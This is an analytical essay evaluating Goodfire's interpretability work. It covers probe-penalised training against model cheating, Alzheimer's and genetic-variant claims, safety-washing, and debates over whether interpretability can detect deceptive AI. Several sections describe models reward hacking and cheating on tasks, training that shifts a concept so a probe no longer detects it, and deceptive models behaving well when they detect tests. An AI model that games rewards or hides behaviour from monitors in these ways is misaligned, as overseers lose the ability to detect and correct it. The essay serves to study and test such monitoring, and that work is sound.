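The same paper includes one of the more promising uses of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so an image classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. The researchers trained a classifier on X-rays in which the drain and the disease always occurred together. They used a language model to search the SAE features for misleading cues, then penalised the classifier for relying on those cues. Without the penalty, accuracy on the worst of four patient groups was 33.3%. With some versions of the penalty, it matched or exceeded the 56.0% that the same classifier reached with balanced training data. This is useful because nobody had to label the drains to choose the features. But each test group had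 only 25 patients, so the margin of error on a score of 56% is about 19 points.

### Has the behaviour gone, or has it moved?

The main objection to training on internal signals is that a probe can stop firing either because the model has stopped the behaviour or because its activations have changed so that the probe no longer recognises it. In the second case, the developer is worse off than before, with the same behaviour and a probe that no longer works. According to Booth, this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers. Goodfire agrees that naive versions have this problem.

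An accurate probe can also make a bad reward for other reasons. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project. A simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. The model was tiny by current standards, but the result shows that a probe can be accurate before training and still be unsafe to train on.

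Fel and colleagues found that a linear probe can stop detecting a concept because the concept has moved to another direction, disappeared from the layer, or remained only in a nonlinear form. As a simple example of the nonlinear case, let x be 1 if the model is cheating and −1 if it isn't, and let c be an unrelated fact that is equally often 1 or −1. If the activations store only c and the product xc, both average zero whether or not the model is cheating, so a linear probe can't detect x. But a later layer can multiply them to recover x, since xc × c = x, and then use it.

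The group ran old transcripts through each trained model and tested the original Countdown probe on them. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, when training could directly adjust the activations to lower the probe's score. In the other versions, where training could only make some attempts more or less likely, accuracy stayed at 87–90%. A new linear probe reached 97–98% in every case. This supports Fel's argument, in reply to the objection, that recalibrating the probe can recover a lost pattern. He adds that more sophisticated tools may find patterns that a new linear probe misses.

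The reply is right about these experiments, but recalibration requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Fel and colleagues had such examples because they knew which old transcripts involved the forbidden file. A developer whose model cheats in a new way wouldn't have them, and if the probe didn't flag the cheating, the developer might not know to look for them.

Repeated recalibration during training can make the problem worse. In a small artificial network, the researchers removed a concept's current direction every ten steps or more often. A linear probe could then detect almost no trace of the concept, but the network still used it in nonlinear form and kept close to the maximum accuracy. A customer should therefore keep the recalibrated probe for testing and not put it back into the reward.

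The Countdown study answers the worst version of the objection. The researchers counted how often the model opened the file, so they didn't have to trust the probe. The model stopped cheating, even in the version that ruined the original probe. But hiding its cheating would have gained it little, because it could earn just as much reward honestly. In the group's mathematical model, a suppressed concept returns faster when it would do more to reduce the remaining error. A harder test would use a task where cheating earns much more reward than honesty.

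Prasad and colleagues used a frozen model to compute the reward, which protects the activations that the probe reads. The model being trained can still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly. Fel and colleagues saw something like this when they used internal signals as the whole reward for making two small models less harmful. The harmfulness score on one test fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but with much longer training the answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Even the selected version of one model answered only 67% of safe prompts that the researchers hadn't used to select it, down from 91%. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", which seems too mild.

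### An experiment that would tell them apart

To tell whether training has removed a behaviour or shifted it to a form the probe misses, a tester needs a record of the behaviour that doesn't depend on any probe. The tester could build tasks with several planted shortcuts and have the software log each use. The tester should train the original probe on examples of only some of these shortcuts. Some tasks should be hard enough that the model rarely succeeds honestly, so that cheating increases its reward.

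The tester would then train copies of the same model with four rewards: the ordinary one, one with the probe penalty, one with a penalty from a random direction, and one with a direct penalty for logged cheating. Each reward needs several training runs, because results can vary a lot by chance. After training, the tester would compare the log from new tasks with the outputs of the original probe and of a new probe fitted to the trained model. The tester should also test the new probe on shortcuts that were absent from its training examples.

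| Logged cheating | Original probe | New probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Any result | Any result | The penalty changed the behaviour |
| Common | Detects it | Detects it | The penalty was too weak |
| Common | Misses it | Detects it | The signal moved, and recalibration recovers it |
| Common | Misses it | Misses it | Recalibration isn't enough |

If cheating becomes rare, the tester should still check both probes on transcripts of other models cheating. The penalty may have reduced the cheating but also broken the monitor, as one version did in Countdown, and the developer would then have no warning if cheating returned.

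### What the results mean for a larger model

The hallucination study used a model with 12 billion parameters, the cheating study used one with 9 billion, and the sycophancy test went up to 32 billion. A company that trains an open model in this range has good reason to try these methods. It can expect some effect on the behaviours that Goodfire studied, though the size of the effect may differ.

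For a much larger model, the results justify only a pilot. The sycophancy penalty worked at all three sizes with similar settings, which is mildly encouraging. Fel expects concepts to be cleaner in larger models, which would make probes more accurate. But a more capable model may also find more ways to satisfy a probe without changing its behaviour. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether their mostly favourable monitoring results will hold at the scale of the leading models.

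Small failure rates also matter more in a larger training run. In the chess test, a 0.4% rate meant cheating on about two of 512 puzzles. At the same rate, a model making a million attempts would cheat about 4,000 times, and ordinary rewards could reinforce any cheating that the probe misses.

The frozen copy makes training more expensive, because the developer has to run a second model throughout. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, so a customer may not need the copy afterwards. They tested this on only one training run, so a customer should repeat the check.

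McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. A customer can do this by withholding several probes and a set of logged tasks from the people who design the reward. But he acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions can fail together. A second linear probe may miss the same nonlinear signal as the first, so at least one test should measure the model's behavior without using its activations.

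## Checking claims of scientific discovery

Goodfire also interprets models that other organisations have trained on biological data, offering to extract any patterns that no scientist has noticed. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire said it had done this for Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models to study brain diseases. Goodfire reported a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers (measurable signs of the disease) and called this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks).

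Work described as a scientific discovery has to establish a new fact. Goodfire's other biological projects have mostly either improved predictions or recovered facts that biologists already knew. Both are useful, but they need different evidence.

### From Pleiades to fragment length

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools. Many fragments are therefore about 167 base pairs (DNA letters) long, enough for one spool and a short connecting stretch. Some letters carry a chemical tag called a methyl group. The pattern of these tags, or methylation, differs between cell types, so it can help identify the type of cell a fragment came from.

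Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl group. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how Prima Mente built an Alzheimer's classifier on Pleiades, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The classifier combines the model's activations for the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person.

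Goodfire looked for the signal behind these predictions in four steps:

1. It trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. They recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its position in the genome less well.
2. It trained an SAE on the same layer and estimated how much each feature affected the Alzheimer's prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
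3. It plotted the activations by fragment length and found a U-shaped curve. The shape of the curve suggested that the model treats some lengths specially, including the 167 base pairs of a typical fragment.
4. It built a much simpler classifier that uses fragment lengths and doesn't need Pleiades. Seven measures of length in each of 354 regions gave 2,478 candidates. Goodfire kept the 11 that its selection method chose in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data.

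The probes show only that the information is present, while the second step is evidence that the classifier uses it. The fourth step is the best part of the design because the simple classifier measures lengths directly, so other scientists can test it without trusting the SAE or its labels.

### A test on 25 people

Goodfire tested the simple classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, whose members differed from those in the first mainly in age and how they were diagnosed. It then built classifiers from two signals that earlier studies had reported: methylation and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

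| Signals used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUC of 0.78 is promising, but the low end of the interval is barely better than guessing. If a test on 250 people, half of them patients, gave the same AUC, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.72–0.84.

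Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than the biomarker classes in earlier literature. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, so the evidence for a difference is weak. Since both classifiers scored the same 25 people, Goodfire could calculate an interval for the difference, which would be more informative.

The comparison also leaves out protein tests. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the preprint that introduced the model, reports state-of-the-art results from combining it with leading protein biomarkers. A clinic that already measures those proteins needs to know whether fragment length adds information beyond what they provide.

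Fragment lengths can also change for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose 30 minutes after a meal and had fallen after two hours. The type of blood tube and the delay before processing also affect fragment lengths. Goodfire guarded against some of these effects by ranking the regions within each person, since the ranks stay the same if a meal shortens the fragments in every region equally.

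Ranking doesn't remove every such effect. Blood left too long in a common type of tube gains DNA from white blood cells, which could change some regions more than others. If the patients' samples were left longer than the healthy people's, a classifier could have learned to detect the delay. The result on a second cohort makes this less likely, though OPTIMA is also an Oxford project. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive because of confounders rather than the disease.

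On a dataset of Parkinson's patients, Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41–0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but the classifier might also have failed because the samples came from a different source. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester would need Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients whose blood was processed in the same laboratory.

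### Was the signal new?

Goodfire wrongly writes that the existing literature had tied Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. A review by Liu and colleagues, published almost five months earlier, describes a small 2020 study by Santamaria and colleagues that found significantly lower concentrations of fragments around 166 and 500 base pairs in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy older people, although the total amount of DNA was similar. Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, cite the same study and suggest that such differences could help with diagnosis.

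Not every study has found a difference. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports a median fragment size of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a gap that could easily be chance. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because fragments in a few regions can get shorter without moving a person's overall median. Goodfire was not the first to link fragment length to Alzheimer's, but it may be the first to have found that lengths in particular regions of the genome separate patients from healthy people.

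Elsewhere in the same report, Goodfire makes the more careful claim that nobody had systematically applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's. That may well be true, but it is a much smaller claim than having found a "novel class" of biomarkers.

Goodfire's confidence also varies with the audience. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for customers, Goodfire qualifies the possible clinical uses with "If validated" and says that laboratory validation is under way and a publication will follow. The research report is a post on Goodfire's website, not a peer-reviewed paper. Yet in July 2026 Goodfire's sales page, *Life Sciences*, still described the work in the past tense as the first major finding of its kind.

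### Known biology in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation that works with Goodfire. It was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Brixi et al. (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that it represents known biological features such as exon–intron boundaries, where the parts of a gene that a cell keeps meet the parts it cuts out.

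Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the DNA model Evo 2. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays SAE features that match known annotations in 100 bacterial genomes. It ranks the features by how well they identify the annotated DNA, and many have very high F1 scores. Because the annotations were already known, these matches test the method but are not new biological discoveries.

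Even as a test of the method, a high F1 score can mislead. Genes cover about 88% of a typical bacterial genome, so a feature active on every letter would identify genes with 88% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 would be about 0.94, although it had learned nothing about genes. For an annotation that covers only 1% of the genome, the same feature would score 0.02. Each score therefore needs to appear next to the score of an always-active feature.

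Simple patterns in the DNA letters may also explain a match. Most introns begin with GT and end with AG, so a feature that responds to those pairs would be active at nearly every exon–intron boundary, as well as in many other places. Genes also tend to have different letter frequencies from the DNA between them. A good baseline is a simple program that counts short strings of letters, since it can use these differences. If a feature scores 0.85 on some annotation and the program scores 0.82, the match is weak evidence that Evo 2 has learned anything more than letter frequencies. The evidence would be much stronger if the program scored 0.30.

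Researchers can also shuffle a stretch of DNA while preserving the frequencies of letters and neighbouring pairs. A feature that stays active on the shuffled DNA probably responds to those frequencies. As another control, researchers can train an SAE on a copy of Evo 2 with random weights, since random language models can also produce features with good labels.

*Nature* published the Evo 2 paper after peer review, but the paper isn't an independent replication of Goodfire's part of the work, because Ho, McGrath and Balsam of Goodfire co-wrote it. A stronger test would be to change a feature, generate DNA with the changed model, and check in living cells whether the DNA has the intended effect. The Arc Institute says the SAE can control features to generate specific sequences, while Goodfire described its own steering experiments as promising but early.

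### Predicting harmful variants with Mayo Clinic

Doctors who sequence a patient's genome often find variants (differences from the usual DNA sequence) whose effect nobody knows. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, including roughly 2 million of uncertain significance. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes work with Mayo Clinic to predict which variants cause disease. The researchers run the usual sequence and the changed one through Evo 2 and train a probe on the difference in activations. The probe uses information about which activations occur together, rather than averaging them along the sequence.

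The predictor reached an AUC of 0.997 on about 839,000 single-letter variants. It also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although the researchers hadn't trained it on any. Goodfire reports that it outperformed existing tools, some of which cover only variants that change a protein. Goodfire is claiming here to have improved a predictor, and the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence for the Alzheimer's biomarker.

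But 0.997 is an average over many easy cases. Variants that cut a protein short are usually harmful, and variants that leave it unchanged are usually harmless, so a program given only the type of variant could also score well. Goodfire addressed this correctly by comparing its probe with other tools across different types of variant. Testers should also put all the variants of a gene in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can gain accuracy by learning which genes usually have harmful variants.

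The database labels have their own weakness, because experts sometimes consult prediction software when they classify a variant. Laboratory measurements avoid this problem. Goodfire reports that the probe transfers to experiments measuring the effects of many mutations in BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR, four genes linked to disease. This is perhaps the best evidence that the probe has learned something about biology as well as about ClinVar.

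Accurate predictions matter most for patients with uncertain variants, but those variants have no confirmed labels to test the predictions against. Goodfire has published its predictions for all of these variants in a free online tool, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer. An outside group could save a copy now, wait for experts or laboratories to classify some of the variants, and count how many predictions were correct. The people classifying the variants shouldn't see the predictions first.

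The tool also generates written explanations of what a variant may disrupt. Goodfire trained further probes to predict known annotations, such as the places where a cell cuts and rejoins genetic messages, and measured how much each variant changes these predictions. A language model then writes the explanation from the results. On 154 well-studied variants, an LLM judge gave these explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from only basic information about the variant.

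That baseline makes the comparison much more useful, because the language model's training data may cover famous variants, and the model has that information in both conditions. Another useful control would be to give the model the probe results for a different variant. If the score stayed near 3.8, the judge would be rewarding plausible detail rather than the correct mechanism.

Goodfire raised the possibility of finding patterns beyond current human understanding, including novel biomarkers, when it described the collaboration's aims. The published method can't do this on its own because, according to Goodfire, its annotation probes can identify only known mechanisms. The company suggests SAEs as a possible way to find unknown ones. Its post describes the predictions as hypotheses that need experimental validation. The preprint, *EVEE*, was still under peer review when the post appeared.

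### The value of a good hypothesis

Goodfire describes its contribution to the Alzheimer's project as "hypothesis triage", or helping scientists decide what to test first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time. The biotechnology news outlet GEN had described brain and immune cell types as the model's predictors of Alzheimer's. Goodfire's analysis pointed instead to fragment length, which is specific and cheap to measure.

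This is a good argument for the work even if the feature labels are wrong. Suppose the nine features encode something that is only correlated with fragment length. The laboratory will still measure length itself in new patients. If length doesn't predict the disease, the laboratory will have lost some time. If it does, the evidence will come from those patients, regardless of how anyone got the idea.

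The benefit of interpreting a model depends on how scientists would otherwise have chosen which candidates to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 candidates per round, and 1% of all candidates are real. If it chose at random, it would find an average of one real candidate every two rounds. If interpreting a model raised the share of real candidates among those tested to 10%, it would find about five per round. But a scientist who knew the cancer research on fragment length might have chosen to test it anyway, and a statistician could have computed the 2,478 measures without Pleiades. Goodfire should therefore compare its success rate with that of a list that experts draw up without the model.

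To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to fix the 11 measures, their weights and the threshold in advance, then apply them to several hundred new people at clinics outside Oxford. The clinics would need to collect blood from patients and healthy people in the same type of tube and process it after the same delay. The study should also include people with other conditions that might affect DNA fragments, such as stroke. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) examined fragment lengths in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people. A group with no stake in Goodfire or Prima Mente should do the analysis.

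A good result would show that these fragment lengths help to detect Alzheimer's. Finding out why would take further experiments, such as checking whether cells affected by the disease release shorter fragments.

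## When an interpretability claim stands in for evidence of safety

A claim that a model is safe covers situations that haven't happened yet, so it is much harder to test than a proposed biomarker, which a laboratory can test on new patients. People can easily mistake a readable feature catalogue or a good demo for a test of safety. Critics use the term safety-washing when someone presents work as evidence that a system is safe but the work doesn't show that.

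The word "safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Adam Scholl applied it to AI in *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. In a paper also called *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used it more narrowly to mean misrepresenting gains in a model's general abilities as gains in safety.

They combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, using the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models). They then measured how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlated with the capability score. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Tests of social bias correlated much less.

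Suppose a developer's old model scores 60 on a truthfulness test and its new one scores 75. If other models as capable as the new one typically score 74, the developer's safety work deserves credit for about one point. Users still benefit from all 15 points, so the correlation with capability doesn't make the improvement worthless. A similar mistake is possible with feature catalogues, though Ren and colleagues didn't study them. A better labelling model can find good labels for more neurons even if the network being studied hasn't changed.

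### Deception, overstatement and enlargement

A vendor that knows its detector misses half of all jailbreaks and advertises "complete protection" is deceiving its customers. If another vendor sincerely believes the same slogan after a few good results, it is making an honest overstatement. Researchers may also publish a careful result that journalists, investors and other researchers repeat without the caveats.

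Outsiders usually can't tell deception from honest overstatement without knowing what the vendor knew, but there are sometimes clues. Goodfire claimed "no degradation on standard benchmarks" for its hallucination work, although one score fell by two points. However, it also published that score, which a company trying to deceive people would have good reason to leave out.

Intent matters when a buyer decides how far to trust the vendor's next claim, but the current claim needs the same evidence regardless.

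### From a quiet feature to an honest model

Suppose a vendor's catalogue has a feature labelled "deception". The vendor runs a customer's model through a thousand conversations, sees that the feature's activation stays near zero, and reports that the model is honest. This conclusion depends on several separate assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The label is accurate | The feature responds to crime stories | Precision on randomly chosen texts that activate it |
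| The feature covers every kind of deception | It misses flattery and misleading omissions | Recall on lies that testers collected without using the feature |
| It responds when the model itself deceives | It responds only to text about deceivers | Matched conversations in which the model lies or tells the truth about the same thing |
| The conversations gave the model an occasion to deceive | It lies only about its own mistakes | Tests with varied triggers and a reason to lie |
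| The result will last | Later training changes the activations | New tests after every update |

The third assumption is the easiest to overlook. A model has to represent Iago's lies to summarise *Othello* truthfully, so a deception feature may be very active even when the model's output is honest. The same feature may be inactive when a model falsely tells a customer "your refund has gone through", because that is an ordinary customer-service sentence. Testing the label on existing passages can't show whether the feature tracks the model's own dishonesty, since the model didn't write those passages. A tester needs cases where the model has information that the refund failed, sometimes reports the failure and sometimes doesn't, and where software has logged the refund's actual status.

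Experience with such features isn't encouraging. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. It adds that attempts to use feature maps for lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods.

If each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A buyer may therefore find every step plausible when the whole argument has only a little better than even odds of working. If the argument fails, the model may still be honest, but the inactive feature is no longer good evidence that it is.

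Even an honest model may be unsafe. It could delete a customer's database and then report accurately that it had done so.

### The claim that neurons are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The essay is a good case for studying safety-washing because it contains interesting research and many careful qualifications, yet readers drew conclusions far beyond what it supports.

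Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. This explanation predicts how the neuron will respond to other images, and some of those predictions have been correct. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

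Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. He got broadly readable networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is good evidence that a network's design affects how readable it is, although "easy to interpret" is his own judgement.

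The figures for language models attracted more attention.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share interpreted | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Criterion | A short explanation captures over half the variance in the neuron's activity | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | A random 500 | Preliminary audits |

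The 2023 criterion comes from the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which reports that GPT-4's explanations met it for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each end of that range is called a pole. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons, and those neurons can still have two unrelated jobs, one for each pole.

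The two GPT-2 XL figures are the closest to a fair comparison because they come from the same network. Its weights haven't changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion. Random selection of the 500 neurons explains very little of the rise, because the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

The choice of criterion can determine whether a neuron passes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a neuron has strength 10 on the 1% of tokens about the *Titanic*, strength 4 on another 10% about other voyages, and zero elsewhere. The variance of its activity is 2.35. The explanation "the *Titanic*" accounts for only 0.91 of that, or 39%, so the neuron fails the 2023 test. Someone who looks at its strongest activations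 would see that it responds mainly to the *Titanic*, and to a related topic, and would pass it.

Either criterion can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. But the weaker activations matter for a safety monitor, because an alarm that went off whenever this neuron was active would be wrong about the *Titanic* ten times out of eleven.

Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how far the auditor goes into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He doesn't consider a single score very important, but kept a rough number because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. He also calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and some of his samples relatively small. However, the essay's subtitle is "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", a much stronger claim than preliminary audits can support before the promised technical paper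 appears.

The audits would be more convincing if they controlled for the auditor's ability to find themes in unrelated examples. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all made in Italy. A clever reader or language model could find a common theme in many random lists. To measure this, a tester could build fake neurons by mixing the top examples of two unrelated ones, hide them among real neurons, and count how many of the fakes the auditor says have one main job.

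Let x be the true share of neurons with one job. Suppose the auditor recognises all of these but also wrongly counts a share r of the mixed neurons as having one job. The reported share is then x + r(1 − x). If the reported share is 90% and r is 30%, the true share is about 86%, which barely changes Cammarata's account. If r is 80%, the true share is 50%.

Separate work gives some support for studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model reaches an output. If this holds up, it weakens one reason for buying an SAE, though it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

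### How the claim grew

Cammarata's argument, quoted by thezvi, has four steps. The first is that networks use one way of learning instead of two. The second is that studying neurons goes much better with modern models and tools than most people expect. Third, he argues that understanding one part makes the next part easier, so a network's own mechanisms should at least be part of the toolkit. The fourth step, which he labels "Highly speculative", is that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

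Many readers went straight from the interpretability claim to its implications for safety. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, said that people could start making alignment into "a 'normal science'". Ball was more careful in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He described a future in which developers switch off cheating and deception inside a model and watch it with a near-perfect "brain scan", but he warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what they mean.

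The general press also connected the claim to safety. In Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, saw the claim as holding the promise of AI as a subservient tool. He also urged caution because the work had not yet been peer-reviewed. The essay gives evidence about which inputs activate neurons, but it does not test whether any model behaves more safely as a result.

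Specialists were much less enthusiastic. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the post defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and said the post gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

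Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because someone can understand each part of a model and still miss what the parts do together, just as a person can know every word in a sentence and not notice that the sentence is a lie. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless by itself but might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more. An auditor has to find the combinations that matter, though most presumably don't.

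Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations matter. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he calls "deception" a "useful initial frame" and says that its building blocks probably have a finer structure that researchers will have to study. So although he made the most optimistic recent claim about neurons, he gives no support to the inference that a model is honest when its "deception" label is inactive. This is largely a case of others overstating a preliminary result, though its title and subtitle made that easy.

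### Can interpretability become reliable enough?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic hoped for tools that, like an MRI scan, could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei argued that developers can't predict or rule out dangerous behaviour well by other means because they don't write a model's rules themselves, and he worried that AI would become very powerful before the tools were ready. His case for funding the research urgently assumes that the tools don't work yet.

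A month later, Nanda replied to hopes of this kind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable ways to check an AI system smarter than people. Existing tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and finding no deception in the explained part doesn't rule it out in the rest. Behavioural tests can also miss deception, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever it detects a test. He therefore recommends using both as layers of a defence, so that no single layer has to be perfect.

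How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same cases as the first. If two monitors each miss 20% of deceptive answers and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. They still miss 20% if both miss the same answers. A buyer therefore has good reason to want an interpretability tool that catches different cases from an LLM judge, even if it is no better overall.

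Amodei and Nanda agree that interpretability research is worth doing and that the tools weren't ready in 2025. They disagree about whether interpretability can ever provide assurance by itself. The evidence since then has favoured Nanda, particularly the tests on unplanted behaviours, where three tools that read a model's internals added nothing to reading the transcript. But those tests involved mostly simple behaviours, and a tool with a low, measured miss rate on natural faults in large models would be strong evidence for Amodei's view.

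DeepMind's interpretability team moved further in Nanda's direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on specific safety problems, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Under this approach, a readable feature has little value unless it helps someone carry out a task.

Goodfire defends its mission by arguing that safety research needs knowledge of a model's internals. In its safety statement, it calls this knowledge "crucial for identifying shortcomings in generative models" and commits to regular safety audits and to working with outside researchers. The argument is reasonable, and Goodfire's work on reward hacking is a fair example of it. But much of the statement describes precautions against misuse of Ember, and these precautions don't show that a customer's model has become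 safer.

Sequoia Capital, summarising its interview with Goodfire's chief executive, argues that behavioural tests aren't enough for critical uses. It compares interpretability to studying a drug's biochemistry as well as its clinical outcomes. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the sceptics. Regulators require clinical trials even for drugs whose biochemistry looks excellent, because many of them turn out not to help patients.

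### Financial interests

Anthropic develops AI models, invests in Goodfire and provides one of the best-known endorsements in Goodfire's publicity. Its 2025 investment was small, at $1 million or 2% of that funding round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Anthropic gains more from a general belief that developers will learn to understand and control powerful models, because that belief makes its main business look safer. Amodei may well hold this belief for good reasons, and he has argued for interpretability research at length. Support from people who don't sell AI models would still be stronger evidence.

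Collaborators such as Patrick Hsu also have interests at stake. Goodfire quotes him crediting its tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, his own institute's model. A buyer can use his praise to decide what to investigate, but needs the published results to evaluate the claim.

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. They explored buying it for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A preliminary research claim can therefore attract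 commercial interest before anyone has checked it.

The talks ended without a sale. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's management saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several AI developers. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three non-profit or specialist evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) to assess its models from inside the company.

OpenAI describes all four firms as independent, but their tasks differ. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor training runs and help with debugging and alignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Apollo has promised two public reports with conclusions and limitations. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat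 Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. He welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but says the access falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

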